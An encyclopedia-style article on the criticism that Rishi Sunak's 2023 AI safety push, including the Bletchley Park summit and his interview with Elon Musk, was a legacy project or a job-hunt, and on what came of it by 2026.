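# Criticism of Rishi Sunak's AI safety push as a legacy project

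## What Sunak did on AI, and the three charges against him

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, was prime minister of the United Kingdom from October 2022 to July 2024. In 2023 he made the safety of artificial intelligence a personal cause. He funded a government team to test advanced AI models, and on 1 and 2 November he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. British columnists, think-tank writers and MPs criticised this work. Some called it a legacy project, meaning a policy that a leader pursues mainly to be remembered for it, or suspected that Sunak was looking for his next job. Others thought a government in trouble had more pressing business, or that the summit had become a substitute for regulating AI at home.

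### Sunak's position in autumn 2023

Sunak had won neither a general election nor his party's leadership contest of September 2022, which went to Liz Truss. Her uncosted tax cuts alarmed the financial markets, she resigned after about six weeks, and Sunak replaced her once his remaining rivals had dropped out. In *Rishi Sunak's first year as prime minister*, the Institute for Government called this a "messy mandate".

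A year later he was about 18 points behind Labour in the polls, close to the average deficit of 17 points that The London Economic reported for the day he took office. In October 2023 the Conservatives lost by-elections in Tamworth and Mid Bedfordshire, two seats they had held with majorities of more than 19,000. A general election was due within little more than a year.

In January 2023 Sunak pledged to halve inflation, grow the economy, reduce the national debt, cut NHS waiting lists and stop the small boats carrying migrants across the Channel. Inflation looked the most promising, having fallen from a peak of 11.1% in late 2022 to 6.7% in September 2023. The economy had grown by only about 0.5% in a year, Jill Lawless (2023) reported in *British leader Rishi Sunak marks a year in office*. The other three pledges looked worse. ITV News reported in *Rishi Sunak makes it to one year as PM*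 (2023) that the debt had reached almost £2.6 trillion, more than 26,500 people had crossed the Channel in small boats since January, and doctors' strikes were hampering efforts to cut waiting lists.

The Institute for Government had already used the word "legacy" in discussing Sunak's whole programme, from a smoking ban to a cancelled railway line. It saw a choice ahead between "policy making for an election, and policy making for a personal legacy".

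### From the white paper to the summit announcement

Sunak's government began 2023 with a fairly relaxed policy on AI. In March it published its plans in a white paper, which proposed five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors. Linkomies noted in *UK aims to be at the forefront of global thinking on AI* that the white paper largely followed principles already agreed at the OECD, a group of richer economies.

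On 24 April Sunak announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on huge volumes of data and able to do many different tasks. The UK Government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, put growth first, promising "sovereign" national capability, pilots in public services and higher productivity. It presented safety mostly as a way to win public trust and so speed adoption, although Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, said the taskforce would prioritise safety.

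The emphasis shifted within weeks. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks from disinformation to "existential threats". Shortly afterwards hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. On 7 June, in Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. The UK Government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the experts' warning. It also advertised the AI sector's £3.7 billion contribution to the economy and the news that Palantir, an American data company, would base its European AI work in Britain.

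### Doubts in June and July

Scepticism started the same week, when questioners in Washington asked Sunak why the United States would listen to a "mid-sized nation". According to Verdict (2023), he answered that this mid-sized country happened to be a global leader in the field.

Chris Grey (2023), in *Could post-Brexit Britain lead global AI regulation?*, took the ambition seriously but doubted that Britain could achieve it. His objections concerned the country's credibility and capacity, not Sunak's motives. According to early press reports, Sunak was proposing an international research centre and a regulator modelled on the one for nuclear energy, and Grey thought these "not terrible ideas" for a country with a strong research base. But Britain had left the EU and so had no seat in the forums where Brussels and Washington were already discussing AI rules, and its governing party disliked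 regulation on principle. Grey also doubted that a state that had still not managed to introduce border checks on European fruit and vegetables could regulate a technology as complex as AI.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at Bristol, went further in an article republished by Inforrm, a media-law blog. He wrote that Sunak's change of heart "could easily be read as an opportunistic intervention" to reposition Britain, and he questioned its sincerity because ministers had consistently neglected present harms such as algorithmic discrimination. He argued that Britain should fix its own policy first, starting with the white paper. Part of his case was weak even then, because he described experts as united in putting the risk of human extinction from AI "close to zero" days after hundreds of them had signed a statement treating it as a priority. His point about the white paper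 did not depend on that claim, and it was raised again in November.

Sunak himself lowered expectations on 4 July, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. Of the 114 questions in the transcript, House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2023), five were about AI, all from Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Clark asked whether the summit would be for like-minded countries or for everyone, including China and Russia. Sunak spoke of "quite early thinking" and of bringing like-minded countries together to talk. He also said an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency was a long way off, and the Jersey Evening Post used the remark in its headline, *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says*.

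Clark asked whether there would be an AI bill in the autumn. Sunak declined to comment on future legislation, but thought the government could "probably do lots of this without legislation". The safeguards he had in mind included watermarking and the licensing of large training runs. When Clark pointed out that the AI companies were calling for legislation, Sunak replied that they wanted guard rails, and that the early stages might need only access to the models and safety tests.

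Freddie Hayward (2023), in *Sunak lowers expectations for global AI regulation*, found this the only consequential part of a dull session and concluded that nobody should expect the summit to transform AI regulation. A prime minister seeking a legacy might have been expected to promote the summit, though Hayward conceded that prime ministers always want to lower expectations.

### The speech of 26 October

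By September the government had renamed its team the Frontier AI Taskforce, using "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and had given it an advisory board that included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written statement to MPs, set five objectives for the summit and said ministers would delay their response to the white paper consultation until they could take the summit's outcomes into account.

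Sunak set out his programme at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, a week before Bletchley. His *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) listed the dangers in rising order: help with chemical or biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks and fraud, and in the most unlikely cases a loss of human control over AI altogether. He quoted the experts' statement on extinction, then told listeners this was not something to lose sleep over "right now".

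Two parts of the speech mattered most to the later argument. The first was Sunak's refusal "to rush to regulate", which he called a point of principle. He argued that governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Britain would first build the capacity to test models itself instead of letting companies mark "their own homework", and he announced an AI Safety Institute to do this. The second was his claim that the £100 million already invested in the taskforce was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. The government had first presented that money, in April, largely as an investment in growth and adoption.

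The other was the way he presented himself. Sunak called AI one of the greatest tests of leadership and said he would not put "short-term demands ahead of the long-term interest of the country". In July the talk had been of like-minded countries, but he now defended inviting China as right though not easy. Success with AI, he said, "could dwarf anything any of us have achieved in a generation". Listeners could take that line as conviction or as a bid for posterity, depending on their sympathies.

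### What the summit produced

Donelan reported the summit's five main results to Parliament a week after it closed (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

- Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI. They agreed to work towards a shared scientific understanding of those risks. The text created no legal duties.
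- A group of "like-minded" governments and leading AI companies agreed to test new models before and after release. The wording left room for manoeuvre: governments would build up testing "depending on their circumstances", and companies would support "appropriate" independent evaluation of their next models.
- The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body under the same chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced partnerships with the new American institute and with Singapore.
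- Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, agreed to chair a report on the state of the science, with advice from experts whom the participating countries would nominate. Sunak's model was the UN's climate panel.
- South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France to hold the next one in person a year later.

Donelan presented all this as a triumph, but she recorded that participants disagreed about which risks should come first. Sunak made a larger claim in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), saying that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". That evening he interviewed Elon Musk on stage in London, which drew much mockery.

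UK Government's *The King's Speech 2023* (2023), which set out the government's programme for the new session of Parliament on 7 November, had one sentence on AI, about continuing to lead international discussions, and no AI bill. The follow-up summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session by video with President Yoon Suk Yeol, and ten countries and the EU backed a network of safety institutes, the UK Government announced. Separately, 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, signed safety commitments, according to the UK Government. In extreme cases, these meant not deploying a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. On the summit's second day, Sunak called a general election. He lost it on 4 July, and Keir Starmer took office the next day as the first Labour prime minister in 14 years, as GZERO Media's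 *From Sunak to Starmer* noted.

### Motive, priority and distraction

Sunak's critics made three accusations and often ran them together. Sanchez-Graells had done so by June, in a short article that questioned both Sunak's sincerity and the state of Britain's own rules. But each accusation can be true without the others, because a politician's vanity or sincerity doesn't determine whether he spends his time well or neglects the hospitals.

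The charge about motive is that Sunak wanted a place in history or a job. The Institute for Government, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, suspected he had "one eye on his legacy" and perhaps another on his future, though it judged the summit a brief success. The best evidence would be private papers or testimony from people who watched him decide. Without those, we have to judge by his conduct, most of which is ambiguous. He was about as far behind in the polls on his first day as a year later, so a sudden collapse doesn't explain why he turned to AI safety in May 2023. The warnings from researchers and company heads fit the dates better. His later advisory posts at Microsoft and Anthropic would have suited a job-hunter, but someone with a real interest in AI might also have taken them. Decisions that hurt him in some way would be better evidence, and inviting China over his critics'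 objections is probably the best example. His own use of the word "legacy" at Bletchley, where he hoped to leave "an extraordinary legacy of hope and opportunity for our children", is weak evidence of his motive.

The charge that other problems mattered more did not depend on doubting Sunak's sincerity. Testing it would require knowing how much of his time, officials' time and money went to AI instead of those problems, and whether more attention could have fixed them. The plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda was waiting on the Supreme Court, and the Bank of England, not the prime minister, set interest rates. The doctors' strikes are a better example for the critics, since ministers could have negotiated. Settling the charge also requires a view on the risk itself, because someone who expects loss of control over AI within a decade will think two days at Bletchley better spent than someone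 who considers it a fantasy.

The distraction charge is that the summit took the place of domestic rules. Ministers did postpone their white paper response until after the summit. They also left an AI bill out of the King's Speech, although Clark's committee had asked for a "tightly-focussed" one in August, as WiredGov's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023) recorded. But these facts do not show that the summit was the reason there was no bill. The government had chosen to rely on existing regulators in March, before anyone had announced a summit, and in July Sunak was already saying that much of the work needed no legislation. Critics would need some evidence that ministers had been preparing a bill, or would have prepared one without a summit to point to.

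## The Bletchley summit as a bid for a place in history

Josh Self, the editor of Politics.co.uk, called the summit a "legacy project" but did not much mind if it was one. His article, *After the AI summit, Rishi Sunak has a potential legacy to cite*, appeared on 2 November 2023, the summit's second day. He found it forgivable for a prime minister 18 points behind in the polls to look past the next election. He suggested that Sunak might need a dignified cause of his own to avoid being remembered as a slightly calmer successor to Boris Johnson and Liz Truss. Sunak had promised a major international event within six months, although some leaders preferred to work through the G7. Self thought this hurry also showed how much Sunak wanted to look like a leader on AI.

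Self added that all prime ministers worry about their legacies, and that a long series of summits "could be a worthy legacy". He also suspected a more immediate purpose, since Sunak's refusal to rush regulation gave him an election dividing line with Labour, which was promising to regulate frontier AI urgently.

A New Statesman newsletter published just before the summit suggested that Sunak had read the polls and wanted to achieve something more memorable than "leading the party to a disastrous defeat", preferably something he could be proud of. It compared the summit to his plan to ban smoking for the next generation, which also promised few votes, and cited Theresa May's commitment to net zero emissions by 2050 as an example of how such policies can define a leader's legacy. But the smoking ban is weak evidence of vanity. The newsletter partly attributed it to Sunak's rumoured personal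 hatred of smoking, so he may simply have been acting on his convictions.

Wired's *Britain's Big AI Summit Is a Doom-Obsessed Mess* (2023), which AIPressRoom republished, reports blunter criticism, some of it from Conservatives. These critics believed that the government had rushed the summit for domestic reasons, so that Sunak could lead the world on something, or pretend to, while he trailed in the polls. Several insiders cited the venue as evidence, since it was a country house 50 miles from London associated with a time when Britain led in computing. One technology executive, who stayed anonymous because he hoped to do business with the government, called it "government by photo op". The choice of Bletchley shows that ministers wanted a symbol, as most summit hosts do, but the place where Alan Turing worked would have appealed to a sincere enthusiast as well as to a self-promoter.

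None of these writers quoted a memo, a minister or an aide on what Sunak wanted. Even Wired's insiders inferred his motives from the polls, the rush to hold the summit and its venue. PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit* (2023) used the phrase "billed as a potential 'legacy'" without naming anyone who had billed it that way. In summit week, people at a fringe event at the British Library told PoliticsHome that Sunak was thinking of his legacy and his next job, but they were also guessing.

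### What the polls and the hurry can prove

Critics usually argued that Sunak must have wanted the summit for his reputation, because he expected to lose the election and a summit on AI could not save him. But a policy that wins no votes only suggests that he was not pursuing it for votes. He might have wanted a place in history, or he might have thought AI was dangerous.

Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, published *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023) on the day of Sunak's Royal Society speech. He suggested that Sunak might have seen AI as "his best chance at a lasting legacy", which could explain why Sunak was holding an international summit before Britain had settled its own rules. In the same paragraph, Gill said that people should also take Sunak at his word that the subject mattered, because the summit was unlikely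 to win many votes. The lack of electoral benefit is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

The summit also had some electoral purpose. The Times's *Rishi Sunak's three goals for AI summit* (2023) agreed that hardly anyone would vote on "the robot apocalypse", but reported that Downing Street hoped the subject would make the 43-year-old Sunak look like the candidate of the future beside the 61-year-old Keir Starmer. The other two goals were to draw attention to the risks of AI, a subject in which the paper described Sunak as deeply immersed, and to show that Britain had recovered from its post-Brexit troubles. Isabel Hardman, in *What has Sunak's AI summit achieved?* (2023), also thought that for Sunak the summit was partly about the country's identity after Brexit.

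The haste also has a rival explanation. According to a UK Parliament transcript, MPs heard that the government chose the date because AI had reached an inflection point. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, and OpenAI and its competitors would release new models in 2024. Anyone who took that seriously would have wanted governments talking before the new models arrived. Sunak has since described his own thinking in similar terms. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalled the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind telling him in May 2023 that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised "even them". This is first-hand testimony, which the columnists lacked, but Sunak has the most to gain from it.

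Some Conservative MPs proposed judging the summit by what followed it. Alicia Kearns told a fringe event at the party conference that the worst outcome would be to hold a summit and then not follow through. After the summit, the former justice secretary Robert Buckland told PoliticsHome, in *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next* (2023), that the plan for further summits encouraged him to think it "wasn't just a publicity stunt". That is a fair answer to the executive who complained about photo opportunities, but not to Self or the New Statesman, because a leader who wants history to remember a policy also needs it to last.

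### Voters' priorities

The complaint that Sunak had more pressing work came up in most of the same articles, usually as an aside. The Times said that two days of discussing AI might feel like "a welcome break" from the Conservatives' predicament. Gill wondered about a "welcome distraction from more prosaic problems at home". The New Statesman doubted that talk of an existential threat, combined with light regulation, would appeal to "a country gasping for security". A columnist in The New World asked why anyone would entrust the planet's technology to a man who could not make his own country's infrastructure work.

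Polls support the critics' view of voters' priorities. Between 4 and 11 October 2023, Ipsos asked 1,017 adults in Great Britain to name the important issues facing the country, without suggesting any answers. In *The economy and inflation remain the country's biggest concerns* (2023), it reported that 38% named the economy, 35% inflation, 31% the NHS, 22% immigration and 16% housing. The full list of answers in Ipsos' *Issues Index October 2023* (2023) includes subjects that fewer than one person in 200 mentioned, such as animal welfare, but not AI. Some people may still have mentioned AI, since 11% of respondents gave an answer that Ipsos grouped as "other". Ipsos found that the same five issues led in November, so the summit did not displace them. The Office for National Statistics (2023) reported higher figures in late October, when 89% called the cost of living an important issue and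 84% said the same of the NHS.

The public gave the issue little attention but was not hostile to the summit. In a Savanta survey of 2,060 people for PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* (2023), 76% said it was important for Britain to host the event and 15% said it was not. People often approve of things in polls that they would never have raised themselves. But only 14% told YouGov that week that they were confident present and future British governments could regulate AI effectively.

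The Ipsos list also shows the limits of using voters' concerns to set a government's priorities. Only 2% of respondents mentioned pandemics, three years after Covid shut down the country, and only 2% mentioned nuclear war. People rarely name unlikely disasters in polls, but they still expect the government to prepare for them. Gill made a similar point, citing Covid as a reason to take low-probability, high-impact risks seriously. He added that it would not help Sunak's legacy if, in hindsight, Sunak seemed to have overreacted.

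### What the summit cost, and the computers nobody had funded

The summit cost £27.7 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That figure covers only the department's own spending, not the time Sunak and his officials gave to the summit. Still, it is a small sum for a government. It is about a quarter of what Sunak had already promised the taskforce, and it would have done little to settle the doctors' strikes.

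The bigger spending promises were for computing. In October 2023 the government announced an £800 million "exascale" supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which would have been 50 times faster than any machine then in Britain. It promised a further £500 million for the AI Research Resource, which pays for researchers' computing power. Labour shelved both in August 2024. In the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* (2024), the department said the Conservatives had promised the money but never allocated it in the department's budget. Andrew Griffith, the Conservative science spokesman, replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year.

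A department can underspend in one year without anyone having set aside £1.3 billion for later years, so Griffith's reply does not answer the criticism. Peter Kyle, the new science secretary, told a House of Lords committee in November 2024 that nobody had been able to show him a single departmental document confirming the funding. Times Higher Education reported that he said the project "did not exist in the first place". Kyle had an obvious interest in blaming his predecessors, but producing such a document would have been an easy way to refute him. The university had spent £31 million on a building for the computer, more than the department spent on the summit.

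Announcing a supercomputer without the money to build it is much better evidence of Sunak's showmanship than the choice of a country house, but money that the Treasury never allocated cannot have been taken from hospitals. Another £300 million for the AI Research Resource was already in place, and Labour let it continue, according to The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding* (2024). In June 2025 Labour committed up to £750 million to a supercomputer in Edinburgh, as announced in the UK government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer* (2025), so it had objected more to the lack of allocated funding than to the supercomputer itself.

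### Martin, Rentoul and Gill's second opinion

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023). His main argument was that governments and companies had never met to discuss the internet's security when it was young, and that everyone now suffered cyberattacks as a result. He thought Sunak had been right to invite China, since global principles would be worth little without its signature. He also told critics that without Bletchley there would have been no summit at all, because Britain had not taken the role from a better host.

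Martin had plenty of reservations. He thought the agreements were thin and that "conference" would have been a better word than "summit", and he feared that talk of extinction would draw effort away from more immediate dangers. He recalled that governments in the early years of cyber security had warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale.

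Martin's case is strong against people who thought the summit achieved nothing. It is weaker on priorities, because he compared the summit only with doing nothing on AI policy. He did not address a critic who wanted Sunak to spend those weeks on NHS waiting lists instead.

John Rentoul came closer to the question of motive in The Independent's *Sunak risked looking like a doofus* (2023). Sunak went ahead with the summit although commentators had widely predicted that nobody would come and that those who did would agree on nothing useful. Rentoul concluded that he had accepted the risk of personal ridicule for the sake of the national interest. This praise is more interesting because Rentoul was himself sceptical that AI would kill everyone. But people who want a place in history also take risks, so Sunak's willingness to gamble suggests that he cared a good deal about the result but doesn't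 show why.

Gill wrote about the summit again after it ended, in the Institute for Government article where he suspected Sunak of keeping "one eye on his legacy". He judged that the results were at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* (2023), from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly called the event a substantive contribution to global AI governance. Gill was less hopeful about what would follow. He wrote that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's claim to leadership, and that its influence might already have peaked. The headline nevertheless said the gamble had "paid off", although by the standard Gill had set in October, it was about three years too early to judge.

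### Gill's test, three years on

Gill had written that Sunak could call the gamble a success if, in three years' time, Britain was at the forefront of an international network and secretariat "setting the global agenda". Those three years ended in October 2026. Gill's model, like Sunak's, was the UN's climate panel, the IPCC.

Britain does have the secretariat of the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair at Bletchley. The British government commissioned the report, and the secretariat sits in its AI Security Institute, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026). The report has become a series, and its second main edition appeared in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) says the countries at Bletchley mandated it. Its credits also list secretariat staff from Mila, an AI research institute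 in Quebec. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources points out. That alone does not disqualify it, because the IPCC doesn't prescribe policy either. More importantly, governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas Bengio's experts had full discretion over their text. That independence makes their findings easier for governments to ignore.

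Britain also became the coordinator of the international network of AI safety institutes in December 2025, the UK government announced. Governments set up the network in November 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its ten members include the United States and the EU, UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reported, but not China. Sunak had defended China's presence at Bletchley against hawks in his own party.

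The institute is probably the strongest part of the record. Labour kept it, and it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute's American counterpart would receive about $10 million that year. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April because of fears about hacking, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. However, it has no power to regulate. The New York Times also reported that companies do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their top models, although the institute advertises "privileged access to their development approaches".

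The summit may account for only part of this. The scientific report began there, but the institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak had funded in April 2023, before he announced the summit, and he might well have made the taskforce permanent anyway.

Britain has done less well on the global agenda. The summits continued, which Self thought would make the legacy a worthy one, but their focus moved away from safety. The AI Action Summit followed Seoul, as the industry trade body techUK recorded, and the AI Impact Summit in India came next. The network of institutes dropped "safety" from its name when Britain became coordinator. The British government had already renamed its institute in 2025 to emphasise threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, Tom Quinn reported for the technology site Digit. That brought the institute's work closer to the practical security problems that Martin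 had wanted governments to concentrate on.

The British approach has still had some influence. The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models that had something in common with it, and the institute has become a template for other countries. Sunak meets Gill's criteria for a network and a secretariat, but he falls short on the agenda, because Gill asked for a network that set it and the one Britain coordinates mostly works out how to measure AI systems. Gill called the summit a gamble, and it has achieved more than most of its critics expected.

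Sunak now thinks he gave AI too little attention as prime minister, although his critics had accused him of giving it too much. *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026) credited him with "something of a legacy" for starting to prepare the country, but Sunak said he wished he had done more and had "spoken to the country more about the change that is coming". He argued that a prime minister can push only a handful of personal priorities through the system, and that AI should be one of the top three. He is a paid adviser to two AI companies, which may influence his view. But his regret about not speaking to the public more is easy to believe, because about half of Britons told YouGov in the week of the summit that they had little or no understanding of AI.

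## The Elon Musk interview and the charge of job-hunting

On the evening of 2 November 2023, a few hours after the Bletchley summit closed, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, owned X (formerly Twitter), and had announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The interview lasted 50 minutes according to ITV News' *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will bring a time when...* (2023), or 40 according to a Sky News analysis republished in Newsio's *Rishi Sunak wanted to impress Elon Musk as he giggled along* (2023).

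No channel showed the interview live. Musk's platform, X, streamed it later, and the New Statesman, whose writer was in the room, reported that X had exclusive broadcast rights and that other channels could take footage from it. The BBC's *'There will come a point when no job is needed'* described a "highly regulated event", with no television cameras allowed in and Downing Street releasing its own pictures. Guests from the technology industry could ask questions, but reporters, who sat in the back rows, could not. The New Statesman's writer blamed Musk, who despised the press, and thought the whole interview had run on his terms.

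Musk predicted that AI would be able to do everything and that "there will come a point where no job is needed", though people could still work for personal satisfaction. He expected everyone to have a "universal high income" rather than a universal basic income. He worried about humanoid robots, which could chase people anywhere and might turn unfriendly after a software update, so he wanted them to have an off-switch. He also thought an AI friend would be good for one of his sons, who found it hard to make friends.

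Most of the British press thought Sunak had fawned. He opened by quoting Bill Gates's praise of Musk, and O'Grady (2023), in *Excited schoolboy Sunak gushes as mentor Musk warns of humanoid robot catastrophe*, compared him to a head boy amazed that his famous speaker had turned up. The complaint that he challenged nothing is slightly overstated, though he did not press Musk on his answers. Henshall (2023), in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, reported that Sunak said work gave people purpose and was uncomfortable with the idea of a world without it, and that he asked Musk about his unorthodox approach to moderating X.

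Musk endorsed Sunak's summit, calling China's presence "essential" and predicting that the event would "go down in history as being very important". Hours earlier he had posted a cartoon mocking the politicians who attended it.

### What the interview did to the summit's coverage

The Guardian reported that Musk's remarks had overshadowed the agreement on testing AI models, and some officials admitted they were annoyed. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who organised the summit for Sunak, said the interview was not part of it. Few viewers are likely to have noticed the distinction, since Musk had attended the summit and Sunak had told the BBC he was glad to have him there.

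The New European's *Sunak’s toadying interview with Elon Musk* made the same complaint, though its columnist had rather liked the summit. The columnist thought that the guest list had been better than expected and that Sunak was about to have a rare success, "so, naturally, he had to throw Elon Musk into the mix". Gill, in his second Institute for Government article, also asked whether Downing Street had needed to give Musk so much control over the framing. But he noted that prime-time news that week had been full of driverless cars and possible cures for cancer, which Sunak would have welcomed. The interview probably harmed Sunak's dignity more than it harmed the public's impression of AI.

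Some people objected to the interview before it took place. Sunak had advertised the event with a video in which the "10" on the Downing Street door turned into the X logo. Tania Duarte, co-founder of the AI literacy charity We and AI, told PoliticsHome that she had thought it was a joke. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, said the choice of Musk supported a suspicion that the government cared more about "being seen to be involved" than about asking the questions that mattered to people. He acknowledged that ministers had started to listen to civil society groups. In a Savanta poll for the PoliticsHome article, 55% of the public thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

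### "The most extravagant job interview in history"

The most common explanation for Sunak's manner was that he wanted a job. Peter Kyle, then Labour's science spokesman, made the accusation in a party statement. Sam Coates, the deputy political editor of Sky News, called the summit one of the "maddest events" he had ever covered. The London Economic reported his remarks and added that insiders were calling the summit "the most extravagant job interview in history". It also mentioned speculation that Sunak wanted a life in Santa Monica.

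Moore (2023) turned the job-hunting charge into a sketch for The Independent, *When Rishi met Elon*. The fictional Sunak constantly praises Musk, then asks how he did and promises to outshine Nick Clegg. Moore published the sketch before the real interview, so it shows that the suspicion already existed but is not evidence of how Sunak behaved.

Nearly every version of the charge mentioned Clegg, who was deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015 and joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2018, where he became its leading advocate to governments. His move made the theory plausible by showing that a Silicon Valley company would hire a senior British politician, but it was not evidence of what Sunak wanted. Gill did not claim to know what Sunak wanted either, but to him, the fact that anyone could consider such a job a suitable next step for a former prime minister suggested that Britain's political establishment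 had lost standing.

The New Statesman's writer mentioned the theory, calling it "Cleggacy", and agreed that the interview had sounded like a job application because so much of what Sunak said praised his own policies. But he thought Sunak was more likely trying to keep the job he had. Musk campaigned against what he called the "woke mind virus" and had begun attacking green policies. Sunak was campaigning on similar lines, so Musk could do for him what a friendly newspaper owner like Rupert Murdoch might once have done. As evidence, the article cited a King's College London paper in which 40% of Conservative voters who had backed Brexit identified as "anti-woke". That shows the audience existed, but not that it followed Musk or would vote for Sunak because of him. A prime minister trying to reach those voters would presumably have talked more about wokeness and green policies and less about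 robots.

The New European's columnist rejected the theory that Sunak was after a job, arguing that looking too keen in public puts employers off, that Musk was too erratic to repay a favour, and that other technology bosses would not want one of his fans. The columnist concluded that Sunak did the interview because he "desperately wanted to do it". That explains the giggling and compliments at least as well as the other theories do, without assuming he had a plan. It also fits Sunak's later habits. By the time Elliott interviewed him in 2026, he had used free online courses to build an AI tool that summarised his favourite podcasts.

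MPs objected less to talking to Musk than to the format. A Conservative backbencher compared it to the argument over inviting China, telling PoliticsHome that the only thing worse than talking to him was not talking to him. A Labour shadow minister agreed that the government had to engage with someone so powerful in the field, but called a question-and-answer session to promote Musk's platform and Sunak's "future job" on the west coast "sycophantic and desperate". Both spoke anonymously before the interview. Official records list a meeting between Sunak and Musk's companies about AI safety and regulation on the day of the interview. The MPs' argument justifies such a meeting, but doesn't explain why the prime minister had to interview Musk himself.

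Sunak defended himself in the Commons on 22 November, when advertisers were leaving X over Musk's latest remarks. Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, said that the world had "cringed" at the "fawning welcome". Sunak did not mention Musk in his reply. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2023), he said that an MP for Cambridge, of all places, ought to understand what technology companies did for economic growth. He added that the world had seen Britain take a lead in defining how to regulate AI.

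### The posts at Anthropic and Microsoft

Sunak later took jobs with two AI companies, Microsoft and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before accepting work. The committee published its letters to Sunak about both jobs on 9 October 2025, 15 months after he left Downing Street. It closed three days later, as ACOBA's *Advice* (2026) on another of his posts recorded.

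Both jobs are part-time senior advisory roles. Sunak told the committee that he would give the companies' leaders his views on the world economy and geopolitics, and that neither role would involve UK policy or contact with the British government. In ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic, the committee set these conditions, and it set nearly identical ones for Microsoft:

- He must not use privileged information from his time as a minister. This condition has no time limit.
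- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the government for the company, use his contacts to help it, or advise it on government bids and contracts.
- For the same two years, he must not initiate any contact with the government on the company's behalf, and must keep to subjects that do not conflict with his time as prime minister.

The two-year limits ended in July 2026, although Sunak's contracts with both companies continued into the autumn. As an MP, he is still subject to Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying. Elliott wrote that Sunak was "paid to keep the regulators at bay", but that does not match the job Sunak described to the committee, at least in Britain.

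In a LinkedIn post reported in Firstpost's *Rishi Sunak joins Microsoft, Anthropic as senior adviser* (2025), Sunak said he would give all the proceeds to the Richmond Project, a charity he had founded with his wife, Akshata Murty. He also describes the pay as going to charity in his entries in the Commons register of interests. Anthropic pays him in shares. UK Parliament (2026) published his declaration that he would receive 3,547 shares for about 70 hours' work over a year. They were worth £373,000 at the company's valuation when the contract began, but the charity could end up with much more or less. In August 2026 UK Parliament published another entry, for £741,735 and about 96 hours. It does not name the payer, but the contract began on 9 October 2025, the day he started at Microsoft.

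### What the jobs reveal about 2023

The critics who predicted that Sunak would work for American technology companies were right about that but wrong about much of the rest. He stayed in the Commons and did not move to California. Musk owns neither employer, and Anthropic competes with Musk's AI company. Sunak estimates that the two jobs take a total of about 166 hours a year, or roughly four working weeks, whereas Clegg became a full-time executive.

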